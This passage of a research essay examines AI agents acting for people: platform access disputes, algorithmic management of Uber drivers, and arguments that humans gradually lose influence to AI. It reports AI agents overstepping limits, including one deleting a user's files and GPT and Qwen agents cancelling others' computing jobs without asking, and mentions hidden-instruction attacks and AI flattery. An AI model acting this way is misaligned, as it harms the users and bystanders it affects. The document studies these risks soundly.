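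None of these studies compares an adviser with a delegate that has the same sponsor. Advised users in Salvi's experiment could have picked another book, and about four in ten did. A delegate with the same instructions might have chosen a sponsored book every time, or users might have rejected its choice at the approval screen. Researchers could test this by giving people the same shopping task and the same sponsored model, once as an adviser and once as an agent that asks for approval before buying.

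### Platforms that turn agents away

An agent that acts in its user's interest still needs other companies to let it use their apps. In China, ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE released a phone with an AI that could operate other companies' apps. The companies behind more than 155 apps, including WeChat and Alipay, then refused to let AI operate those apps, according to 智械岛.

Chinese agents therefore work best with their makers' own services. Alibaba's agent claimed compensation for a user's delayed flight, turned down a voucher and got 70 yuan in cash, but it may not be able to do the same outside Alibaba's services. An agent from Ant, an Alibaba affiliate, can take a user as far as choosing a cinema seat, but the user has to pay for the ticket herself.

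In the United States, Amazon has blocked Muse. It also sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose agent can shop for its user. Amazon complained that Comet entered customers' accounts while posing as an ordinary browser, and that Perplexity had ignored requests to stop. Perplexity argued that an agent should have the same permissions as the person it works for.

In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She found strong evidence that Comet had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court paused the order later that month. Neither ruling decided the case, but under Chesney's reasoning customers can't authorise an agent to use their own accounts if the platform objects.

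Amazon has good reasons to be careful. A website can have trouble telling a customer's agent from a thief who has the customer's password. Hidden instructions on one site could make an agent misuse its access to another. If an agent orders the wrong thing, the shop has to deal with the return and the angry customer. Agents do make serious mistakes. Axios reports that an agent belonging to Summer Yue, who works at Meta, deleted files from her computer.

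Amazon also earns more than $68 billion a year from advertising, according to 智械岛, and ads are unlikely to influence an agent that goes straight to the cheapest product. Amazon could be protecting both security and its ad revenue. But if it still refused an agent that identified itself, accepted spending limits and took responsibility for its errors, security would be a less convincing explanation.

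The companies that make agents could become gatekeepers themselves. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, summarises *New Gateway, Same Gatekeepers*, a report he co-wrote for the Open Markets Institute. He argues that if a few companies dominate, they could charge merchants excessive commissions, favour partners and advertisers, and use what they know about each person to set the highest price that person will pay. Google already has an advantage that start-ups can't match, because it can connect its assistant to Gmail, Maps, Android and many of its other products.

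Colville thinks commercial pressure will "almost certainly" push a dominant company towards such abuses. That goes further than the evidence, because six large companies have released personal agents since mid-2026 and are still competing for users. But competition protects people only if they can easily switch.

### Portability, open access and loyalty

Portability would let people take an agent's memory to a rival, making it easier to leave. The ability to leave is the part of meaningful control that consumer agents currently support least. European data-protection law already gives people a right to move data they have provided, but regulators don't read it as covering what a company has inferred about them, which may be the most valuable part of an agent's memory. OpenAI would also have to let users see a dot's memories before they could decide which ones to take.

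A full export is risky because it would contain other people's emails and messages, and anyone who tricked a user into sending it to a fake service would get all her exported data at once. Notes that one model made for itself may also be of little use to another.

Some people avoid the problem by running an agent on their own hardware. MK's *Your AI agent will run your errands* describes Danny John Kurian, an IT consultant in Bengaluru who uses the open-source agent OpenClaw to track his groceries and summarise his email. He can inspect and change the whole setup. Few people have his skills, though, so this independence is likely to follow the second level of the digital divide, the gap in digital skills.

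Open access would require platforms to admit agents that customers have authorised. It would most help people whose agents come from small companies, because Google or Meta can negotiate access for theirs. Platforms could reasonably demand identification and limits on what an agent may do. Some of this is practical, since Meta's Muse can pay with a card number that works only once. The harder objection is that if agents skip the ads that help pay for a marketplace, it may charge sellers more, and customers who shop for themselves would share the cost through higher prices.

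A duty of loyalty would directly address whom the agent serves. The law already requires trustees and lawyers to put their clients' interests ahead of their own, and legal scholars including Jack Balkin have proposed similar duties for companies that hold people's data. Under such a duty, an agent's maker couldn't choose the $55 plan for Sally in order to earn the commission.

This would help users who delegate to an agent more than users who only take advice from one, because those who take advice can discount what a biased adviser tells them. Telling a user who delegates about a commission only helps her decide whether to use the agent.

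Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's idea in 2019 because a company's directors also owe duties to its shareholders. A company that lives on advertising can't easily be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. Enforcement would also be hard, because a disloyal choice can look like a reasonable one. Regulators could test an agent as the shopping experiments did, by giving it the same task many times with the commission switched on and off at random. If the agent chose a product more often when it paid a commission, regulators would have evidence that no single customer could collect.

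A loyal agent also has to be loyal to something in particular. In a paper on agents summarised by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Michael Schrage gives the example of a finance chief who tells her agent late at night to clear a queue of 17 decisions. An obedient agent does what she wants while she is tired, perhaps at the expense of her interests in the morning, when she has to defend those decisions.

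Schrage proposes a written charter that sets out which decisions the agent may make alone, and a holding period in which the user can examine a proposed decision and the reasons for it. He has not tested either. The delay would also use up some of the time people hope to save by delegating, and a user who never reads the reasons would again be approving decisions by reflex.

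## Drivers and couriers managed by software

Sally can tell her agent what to look for, and she can switch it off if she dislikes the results. An Uber driver has no such power over the software that offers him trips, sets his pay and can suspend his account. The company chose the software, and he can escape it only by giving up the income. About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Simet and Bacciarelli work for Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for stronger protection.

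Researchers call this kind of control algorithmic management. Much of the software is simpler than a chatbot, but people have worked under it for more than a decade, far longer than anyone has had a personal AI agent. Their experience suggests that drivers keep many small choices but have little influence over what determines their income, and that those who can't afford to stop working have the least freedom.

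### What a driver sees at each step

When a passenger orders a ride, the platform's software offers the trip to a driver, who has a few seconds to accept before it goes to another driver. The app then gives directions and records the journey, and the passenger can rate the driver out of five stars. Uber drivers in Britain see only part of this process.

| Step | What the software does | What the driver sees |
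|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Picks a driver for each trip | His own offers, but not the reasons for them |
| Pay | Calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately | His own pay, and a weekly average of Uber's cut |
| Rating | Combines passengers' scores | His average score |
| Deactivation | Flags suspected fraud and low ratings | A blocked account, which he can dispute |

Drivers used to know even less about the trips they accepted. Rosenblat and Stark (2016), in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, studied Uber drivers' experiences for nine months. Uber then promoted its drivers as entrepreneurs, but it hid the destination of each request and gave them about 15 seconds to accept. A driver could cross town for a trip that paid the minimum fare, and Uber could suspend drivers who turned down too many requests.

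Uber now shows British drivers the pay for a trip before they accept it. Workers on some platforms still don't always know what a job will pay when they have to decide whether to take it, according to a report by the British union federation TUC (2026).

In a 2020 review of research on algorithms at work, Katherine Kellogg, Melissa Valentine and Angèle Christin described six ways employers use them. Employers direct workers by restricting their options and recommending actions, evaluate them by recording and rating what they do, and discipline them by rewarding some and replacing others. A ride-hailing app can do all six by hiding a destination, pointing to a busy area on a map, logging the route, collecting passengers' ratings, offering a bonus and closing an account. Human supervisors do similar things, but Kellogg and her co-authors argue that software does them faster and more comprehensively,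 and that workers find it harder to see how it does them.

### Many small choices

Workers under this kind of management can have a lot of freedom in how they do a job but much less control over whether they get another. For a study published in 2019, Alex Wood and colleagues interviewed 107 online freelancers in Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa and surveyed 679. Clients rarely watched them work, and many could choose their hours and do varied, complex tasks. But the platforms ranked freelancers by their ratings, so they needed good ratings to get the next job. Many worked through the night or went without sleep to keep clients happy.

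Every few minutes, a ride-hailing driver decides whether to take a trip, head for a busier area or go home. Lindsey Cameron, who studied these drivers over seven years, found that some followed the app's suggestions while others tried to manipulate it. Both groups felt skilful and in charge, and both kept working in ways that served the company. She argues that making these frequent, narrow choices leads drivers to consent to the system.

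A driver can refuse a £6 trip but can't ask for £8. One driver recalled that when he complained to Uber about its share of a fare, the company replied, "you saw the upfront price, you took it, that means you accept it". Much like the people in Yang's experiment who approved an AI's letter, he had formal control over whether to take the trip, but Uber had set the terms.

Drivers also can't be sure that they won't be penalized for refusing trips. That driver took part in workshops run by researchers at Oxford, where one participant described turning down two trips, getting no more offers and wondering, "Is the system trying to ignore me?" Demand might have dropped, but because he couldn't tell, he felt pressure to accept the next trip whether it suited him or not. Drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch that they had accepted unsafe rides for fear of losing their ratings or accounts.

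A worker's freedom also depends on how badly they need the money. A 2020 study by Juliet Schor and colleagues drew on 112 interviews with people who earned money through seven platforms, including Uber, TaskRabbit and Airbnb. Those who relied on a platform for basic expenses had less freedom and were less satisfied than those who used it for extra income. A nurse who drives on Saturdays to pay for a holiday can go home when fares are low, while someone using the same app to pay Monday's rent takes what it offers.

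Schor and her co-authors concluded that platforms free-ride on conventional employers, whose wages and benefits let people treat platform work as optional. The interviews can't rule out other differences between the two groups, but the result makes it unlikely that the software alone determines how much control people have.

### What an audit found about Uber's pay

Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and in the rest of the UK by that summer. Before then, it charged passengers by time and distance and kept a fixed share of the fare, first 20% and later 25%. Now it calculates the fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using the location, the time, the chance that someone will cancel and other factors it doesn't disclose. It also stopped showing drivers what passengers paid, and it forbids them to ask.

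For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) worked with Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that helps people use data-protection law to obtain the records a company holds about them. Together, 258 drivers supplied records of more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024, including passengers' fares for most of that period.

| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
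| Driver's pay per hour, counting time spent waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Driver's pay per hour, leaving out waiting | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's median cut | 25% | 29% |

The pay figures cover the year before and the year after the change. They account for inflation but not for what drivers spend on fuel, insurance and repairs.

Pay fell by 14% on the first measure and 3% on the second. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a ruling that drivers are working whenever they are logged in and available, but Uber still pays them only from when they accept a trip until they drop off the passenger. It can therefore add drivers, which shortens passengers' waits, at almost no cost to itself. One driver in the audit said, "They have no cost, but we have cost". In most months since 2023, drivers in the audit spent more time waiting for a trip than carrying passengers.

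Before the audit came out, an Uber spokesman responded to media reports of cuts as high as 47% by saying that such figures were "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that Uber's share had been stable for years. Binns and colleagues partly confirm this, because the mean cut was still 25%. But the average cut per trip can stay the same while Uber's share of total fares rises a lot. If Uber takes 25% of both a £10 fare and a £40 fare, it keeps £12.50. If it takes 10% of the smaller fare and 40% of the larger one, the average cut is still 25%, but Uber keeps £17.

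Uber's actual cuts followed this pattern, rising with the fare. It took more than half the fare on some trips, while on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. After paying the driver, Uber kept £11.70 for each hour spent driving passengers between March 2023 and October 2024, up from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022. Some of that 38% increase may be inflation, since Binns and colleagues mention no adjustment for it here. Uber also has to cover its other costs from the money it keeps.

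Under the fixed commission, Uber and its drivers both gained from higher fares. Now Uber can charge a passenger more without paying the driver more. In the economic model's terms, the company's bias has grown, and drivers can't easily measure it. Since December 2024 Uber has sent them a weekly figure for its average cut, but it gives no figures for single trips. It also subtracts passengers' discounts and outside fees, such as London's congestion charge, from its share.

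Of the 114 drivers with records for both full years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more, though the two groups had earned similar amounts before. Neither hours worked nor experience explained the difference.

Some critics suspect that platforms pay people according to what each will accept. *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Dubal, 2023) argues that companies use detailed data about workers to pay them personalised and unpredictable hourly rates. The TUC says platforms use dynamic pay to continually test how little workers will take. Uber's chief executive told investors in 2024 that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' behaviour.

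That statement shows that Uber tailors its offers, but not that it offers less to desperate drivers. The audit can't show this either, because drivers whose pay fell may have worked in different areas or taken different trips. To test it, researchers would need to compare what Uber offered different drivers for the same trip at the same moment.

Binns and colleagues also measured how predictable pay was. They trained a model on one year's trips and used it to predict the next year's pay from more than 60 variables, such as distance and time of day. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored far below zero on trips from 2023. Experienced drivers' knowledge of which trips paid well had probably lost much of its value too. A model trained on 2023 scored 0.89 on trips from 2024,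 so drivers could learn the new patterns if Uber stopped changing them.

The audit has limits as a test of dynamic pricing. The 258 drivers volunteered, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to do so. Passenger demand and the number of drivers also changed around the same time, so Binns and colleagues can't say how much of the fall in pay the new system caused. They can more confidently attribute the varying cuts to the system, because these follow directly from it.

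### Suspended without a human decision

In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €825 million over automated suspensions between 2018 and 2022. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber's systems had suspended drivers suspected of taking detours to inflate fares or of accepting trips they didn't intend to complete. The authority found that software had also temporarily suspended drivers with low ratings and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low.

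Uber is appealing the fine. It says the fraud suspensions were usually brief, that drivers could dispute them and that it never automated permanent removals. It also calls the fine disproportionate, arguing that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers a single year and leaves out drivers suspended on suspicion of fraud. Uber has since stopped the practices, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

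Even a brief suspension can cost someone a week's rent, and the software can suspend people by mistake. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. Workers with a grievance may have been more likely to answer.

Remedies can also be slow. The Dutch case began with a collective complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers, which the French regulator received in 2020, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The drivers waited six years for a decision, and the fine doesn't compensate them. A Swiss digital-rights group, PersonalData.io, is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

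### Pooled data, refused trips and apps that act for drivers

A single driver's records would have shown that his pay had fallen, but not whether other drivers' pay had fallen too. By pooling records, drivers could see how Uber divided fares across thousands of trips. Workers for the American delivery service Shipt had earlier pooled their pay data through a tool called the Shipt Calculator. FairFare, a similar project for American ride-hailing drivers, influenced a Colorado law that requires platforms to show drivers the fare, distance and direction before they accept a trip.

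Pooling drivers' data takes a lot of work. Each British driver's data arrived in 40 to 45 files with nothing linking payments to trips, so Binns and colleagues had to match them by time. A year of fares was missing after Uber changed its systems. Companies often hand over the records only after complaints to regulators or pressure from lawyers, and someone then has to keep years of data on drivers' movements secure. The audit also gave drivers no power to change what they had found, and they need a court, a legislature or a union to do that.

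Drivers can also turn down bad trips. This works better if everyone does it, because a refused offer goes to another driver who may be more desperate. In 2019 the broadcaster WJLA reported that drivers at an airport near Washington were switching off their apps together just before flights landed, to make Uber raise its prices. This is easier at an airport, where drivers wait in the same car park and can talk to each other, than across a city, where they may never meet.

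Individual drivers don't clearly earn more by refusing trips. In the British audit, drivers whose hourly pay held steady or rose tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered than those whose pay fell, but they may have accepted more because Uber offered them better trips.

Some drivers also use software of their own. Mystro, an American app, accepts or rejects requests from Uber and Lyft according to rules that the driver sets, such as a minimum rate per mile. Drivers who use it are delegating some decisions while another company's software manages them. It saves them from reading each offer while driving, but it can only choose among the offers the platforms send. If half the drivers in a city set a high minimum, those with a lower one get the trips, unless there are too few of them to meet demand.

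Such tools also depend on the platforms. Para, another American app, showed couriers for the delivery company DoorDash their full tips, part of which DoorDash hid until after delivery. In 2021 DoorDash sent Para a legal demand to stop. Amazon's refusal to admit shopping agents raises the same problem, but its customers can shop elsewhere more easily than a courier can replace a main source of income.

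### The Platform Work Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, makes it easier for platform workers to claim employee rights. If a platform controls someone's work, the law must presume they are an employee unless the company proves otherwise. The European Commission estimates that companies wrongly classify one in five platform workers as self-employed, which can deprive them of the minimum wage and sick pay.

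The rules on software also cover people who really are self-employed. Platforms must tell them which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, what data the systems use and which factors count most. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional or psychological state. At least every two years, they must assess how the systems' decisions affect people and involve workers' representatives in the assessment.

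Suppose an app's software flags a driver for a suspicious detour. Under the directive, a human must decide whether to suspend him, and the company must give him written reasons by the day the suspension starts. He can ask for a review, and the company has two weeks to answer. If the decision infringed his rights, the company must correct it or compensate him.

European data-protection law already banned fully automated decisions with serious consequences, which is why the Dutch authority could fine Uber. Companies could satisfy such a ban by hiring someone to click "suspend" whenever the software recommended it, like the "toothless" reviewers Mello and colleagues worry about in health insurance. The directive tries to prevent this by requiring platforms to ensure that the people who oversee the software have the training and authority to overrule it, and by protecting them from dismissal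 for doing so. But a reviewer with 200 cases to clear by evening will probably still follow most of the recommendations.

The directive gives drivers less help with pay. They can ask why the software paid them a certain amount, but the directive doesn't ban dynamic pricing or require a human to set the rate. Social Europe's *Platform work directive the clock is ticking* criticised an earlier draft for barely addressing low pay and unpredictable schedules. That criticism still applies to the self-employed, who have no minimum wage.

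EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to Haász's (2026) article on the Hungarian news site 444, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that hadn't published a draft.

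The delay matters because workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their own country has passed a law. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that are late. Unions also worry that some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*).

Uber responded to the directive by calling for national laws that protect workers while "maintaining the independence they prefer", according to the Luxembourg magazine Delano. Many drivers do value choosing their hours. The directive doesn't forbid that, but a company that has to pay people while they wait has a reason to limit how many can log in at once. Some drivers in the Oxford workshops would have welcomed such a limit, and one suggested that Uber introduce set hours, but a student who drives only between lectures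 might lose out.

Spain's experience suggests that a law may not change much until someone enforces it. The 2021 Rider Law made food couriers employees and set rules on algorithmic transparency, but Glovo, the country's largest delivery company, kept using self-employed riders, according to EUobserver. *EU pushes to reclassify platform workers but how will platforms react*, published in Social Europe, found that a platform had changed its operations to get round the law and had faced no penalty a year later. Glovo announced only in December 2024 that it would start employing its Spanish riders. The authorities are seeking about €450 million from Glovo in unpaid contributions and fines.

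### What drivers' experience suggests for other users of AI

None of these studies compares drivers with people who ask AI for advice or delegate tasks to it, so any lesson for those users is an inference. Schor's finding about dependence is probably the most applicable to them. Sharp and his co-authors, who proposed the idea of agentic inequality, likewise expect people who rely heavily on an agent to be hurt most if its maker raises the price.

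A driver can't see what other drivers earn for the same trip, just as someone with a weak bargaining agent can't see the price a better one would have got. Pooled records could help in both cases. Anyone in the EU or UK can ask a company for the personal data it holds about them, so users of a shopping agent could combine their purchase histories and check whether it favoured sellers who paid a commission. They could do this without waiting for a regulator, though favouritism would be hard to prove without the random variation that a regulator's test could supply.

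A driver who moves to another platform also usually starts again with no rating, even after years of five-star trips. A user who switches AI agents may similarly lose the old agent's memory of her preferences, but that is mainly an inconvenience, whereas the driver may earn less for weeks.

Sally's case differs from the driver's in whom the software serves. Her agent is supposed to pursue the goal she gives it, and its maker has some reason to please her because she can cancel her subscription. Uber is the other party to the driver's bargain over pay, and its software pursues goals he didn't set. Better oversight of the software would not remove that conflict of interest. An independent translator who relied on an AI agent to find clients would start out in Sally's position, but she would end up in the driver's if the agent's maker also began to set her rates and decide which clients she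 saw.

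## The argument that humans as a whole lose influence

Uber's drivers have some power over the company because it needs them. If enough of them switch off their apps, passengers wait longer and Uber loses fares. Driverless cars would take that power away. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people in general could lose influence in the same way, as AI takes over their work, their decisions and even their role as companions. They think this could happen step by step, without any AI trying to seize power, and could leave humanity permanently unable to direct its own future.

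The argument is about humanity as a whole, so it doesn't show whether people who delegate to AI do better than people who only get advice from it. But who has agents, and how good those agents are, could affect how fast people lose influence and who loses it first.

### How the argument runs

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, though with terrible exceptions. Voting, strikes and boycotts are part of the reason. A larger part, they think, is that these systems depend on people. Shops sell coffee because customers have wages to spend, and customers have wages because someone needs their work. A dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Even harmful ideologies have had limits, because a movement that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them.

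AI could end this dependence. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the rest to people. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone has to decide what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do both, along with nearly all other mental work, better and more cheaply than people.

Competition then rewards those who replace people with AI. A company that has staff check every AI decision is slower than a rival that doesn't, and a government that keeps humans in charge of its defences may fear one that has automated them. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours, points out that early adopters initially gain power. Politicians with AI advisers win elections, so their opponents get AI advisers too. A company's board finds out only later that its share price collapses whenever it overrules the AI.

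Losses of human influence in one area also spread to others. Companies can influence both the state that might restrain them and the public opinion that might restrain the state. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape policy and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers could do the same to weaken rules that protect human jobs.

In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live well but have little say in what the economy produces or what the government does. In the more extreme one, AI operations outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that increased automation permanently disempowers people only if they have also lost every realistic way of changing the arrangement.

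### A state that no longer needs its workers

About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). Suppose a smaller country's government raises $100 billion a year, $75 billion from wages and the rest from company profits. If it neglects schools and hospitals until wages fall by a fifth, it loses $15 billion a year.

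Twenty years later, AI does most of the work. Revenue has doubled to $200 billion, but only $10 billion comes from wages. The same neglect would now cost the government $2 billion, or 1% of its revenue. It could easily afford better schools but would have lost most of its financial reason to provide them. A general strike would barely affect it, and if AI also ran much of the police and army, the government would have less to fear from protests.

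Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can therefore give their citizens less attention. Norway is an exception, since it was already a democracy when it found oil and still is one. This suggests that a government's finances don't fully determine how it treats people, and that strong institutions help if they exist before the money arrives. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, draws a similar lesson and argues that governments should pass such taxes before they lose the incentive to look after citizens.

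### Owners and voters

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson accepts that wages could disappear but doubts that all humans would lose economic power. He argues that when nobody earns wages, income goes to whoever owns capital, and by default those owners are human. They can have AI invest for them, and they can refuse to pay for films, ideas or services that harm them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, makes a similar point about politics, where humans keep the power to vote and to regulate AI.

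Jan Kulveit replied to Davidson in the comments that legal ownership may bring little real control. For example, Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much it collects or how the money is used. Another commenter objected that Charles I was executed, and that later kings gave up power partly because they had seen what could happen to them. On that reading, the example fits a violent takeover better than a gradual one.

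Property also depends on a state that protects it. In the same discussion, someone replying on Kulveit's behalf compared a worker with a pensioner. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, while a pensioner who loses his pension may go hungry. If everyone lived on investments, everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

Davidson doesn't expect ordinary people to do well by default. He thinks a small number of owners, executives and officials could end up with nearly all the power. He guesses that this, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, is ten times as likely as all humans losing power to AI that does what people want. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes one way power could become so concentrated. Dictators have always needed supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, but obedient AI could do that work instead.

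The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the people at the top keep control. For someone with no shares and no useful agent, it may make little difference whether a few rich people control the decisions or nobody does.

### Agents that speak for people

Davidson suggests that everyone could have an AI that represents their political interests, and Kulveit and colleagues include AI delegates among their proposed remedies. Handing decisions to such AIs might increase people's control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also argues that humanity could keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. A patient whose agent gets her bill cancelled has this kind of control on a small scale.

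But companies may not sell such agents, or people may not want them. Davidson, trying to make the best case for the other side, imagined customers who preferred flattering AI and developers who stopped offering truthful models because those models made them look bad. There is some evidence for the customer preference. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could have distorted their beliefs or choices.

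Kulveit also argues that a government's AI would serve the government as an institution rather than any particular person in it. Officials might end up approving whatever it recommended. Davidson asks why the officials wouldn't notice this and change the AI's goals. In the health-insurance example, reviewers can legally reject a recommendation, but Mello and colleagues worry that many feel pressure to accept it.

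### Wages and taxes

Human work may also stay valuable. In *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), the US think tank ITIF calculates how far workers' share of national income would have to fall before tax revenue fell too. Because the economy keeps growing, the share would have to drop from 57% to about 52% in one year, or to about 21% over ten years. ITIF finds this barely plausible, since workers who lost their jobs to earlier technologies usually found new ones.

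ITIF's growth rate of about 4% a year seems to include inflation. With real growth of 2%, the same formula gives a ten-year threshold of about 39% instead of 21%. Kulveit and colleagues also care more about where the government's money comes from than how much there is. At ITIF's own ten-year threshold, the government would collect as much as it does today, but only about a third would come from labour, down from more than half.

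Workers' share of US income has been falling. It was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, down from 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. In the third quarter it was 1.6% lower than a year earlier, according to FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). Much of the decline happened before anyone used chatbots at work. The economist Gregory Daco, whose figures appear in Shopifreaks' *Workers’ share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%* (2026), attributes recent productivity gains mostly to older automation, cautious hiring and investment. The figures therefore fit the argument's first steps but are weak evidence that AI caused the decline.

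If wages collapse, states can redistribute. Korinek and Lockwood recommend moving from taxes on labour to taxes on consumption, and suggest public funds that own shares in AI companies. They also consider a more distant stage at which AI systems run companies and reinvest nearly everything, leaving little profit or human spending to tax. Governments might then have to tax the resources that the systems accumulate. This would be harder for a country that imports its AI, because some of the profit goes to owners abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models such a country.

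Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution wouldn't solve the problem, because people who have lost their leverage as workers would depend on the state for income when the state no longer depended on them for taxes. Davidson proposes giving everyone a sum to invest and letting them spend only the returns, so that the state wouldn't have to decide every year whether to keep paying. This would reduce the dependence, though a government that no longer feared its citizens could still confiscate the money.

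### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the argument leaves out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the loss of influence worse but not feedback that slows it, such as protests, new political movements or a change in how people see AI. Jedlička expects conflict to interrupt or even reverse the process. Fear of advanced AI could cause an upheaval before the AI arrives.

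Uber's drivers did resist, but the eventual fine brought them no compensation. Jedlička is right that society is unlikely to become disempowered without conflict, but the people who resist may still lose.

Davidson adds that a gradual problem leaves people time to respond, with better AI to help, so most of the work could wait. The main reason not to wait is that the process might weaken the things people would use to respond, including their votes, their unions and their ability to find out what is happening.

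### An assistant that helps one person at another's cost

If delegation is unequal, people with the best agents might keep their influence longest. In Project Deal, people with the stronger model got better prices, and Davidson expects power to concentrate among those who own and control AI. But an early lead may not last. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who were rich and well connected at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

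Some of the influence that a person with a capable AI keeps may also come from other people. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a manager whose AI keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms. The bookings aren't intended to harm the rest of the team, but they make it harder for the others to arrange their own work. Yang and colleagues call this bystander disempowerment.

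Yang and colleagues tested it in gridworlds, simple simulations in which software agents move around a board of squares. Each five-by-five board had a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each headed for a goal, which reappeared elsewhere once they reached it. The researchers trained the assistant to help only the user.

They measured power by how much an agent's actions affect where things end up. Suppose the bystander is equally likely to move up, down, left or right, and each move leads to a different square. Anyone who sees where it ends up knows which move it made, so its power is 2 bits of information. If boxes block two of the moves and it stays put after either, its power falls to 1.5 bits. If they block all four, its actions make no difference and its power is zero. The researchers looked three moves ahead and added up the results over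 each run, giving

bystander's loss = its power with a random assistant − its power with the trained assistant.

They then generated 100 boards for each of four kinds of assistant. The table shows how often the bystander lost power.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to increase the user's power | Trained to help with the user's likely goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
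| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The 96% comes only from the assistant that could freeze the bystander for three steps and was trained to help with the user's goal. Yang and colleagues think it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The assistant with the same ability but the other training goal had the lowest rate in the table, so giving an assistant more abilities didn't always make things worse for the bystander.

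Their definition counts any loss, however small, so some cases may be due to chance. The count also depends on the comparison with a random assistant. On one board, the bystander began trapped in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant left the box in place. A random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by luck, so this counted as a loss, although the bystander would have been just as stuck with no assistant.

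The researchers also trained the assistant to increase the power of both the user and the bystander. Of 106 boards on which the bystander had lost power, this raised its power on 52% and made no significant difference on the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, and someone would have to decide how much the bystander's power should count.

The study supports the claim that an assistant can take power from a bystander without anyone intending it, but it can't show how often this happens among people. Boxes and walls on a tiny board make conflict likely, and the simulated bystander can't complain, bargain or get an assistant of its own. If other patients' agents took every cancelled ultrasound appointment as soon as it appeared, Sally could complain to the clinic or get an agent too. Either would take time or money, and if she got an agent, the next patient without one would be worse off.

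### Whether agents speed up the loss or slow it down

That pressure could make unequal delegation speed up the loss of influence for everyone. Each person has a good reason to keep up with others by getting an agent, but as more people do so, it becomes harder for anyone to manage without one.

Sharma and colleagues connect this argument with the small losses of control they found in individual conversations. They expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before competing with fully autonomous agents. If those teams outperform people working alone but produce work that reflects people's values less well, important work will gradually stop reflecting what people want. Suppose a council asks residents about clearing a forest, and most of them send in whatever a chatbot drafts. The council gets more comments than ever but may learn less about what residents think.

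Widely available agents might instead slow the loss of influence by letting ordinary people keep up with companies and governments. But experiments on shared resources suggest that giving everyone an agent isn't enough. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single AI agent serving a whole group with a team in which each person had their own agent. In one set of tests, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents that could message each other achieved 30%.

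Separate agents often failed to act in large groups. Some GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Groups usually scored higher in runs where agents did this, so a good result for the group could hide a loss for particular users.

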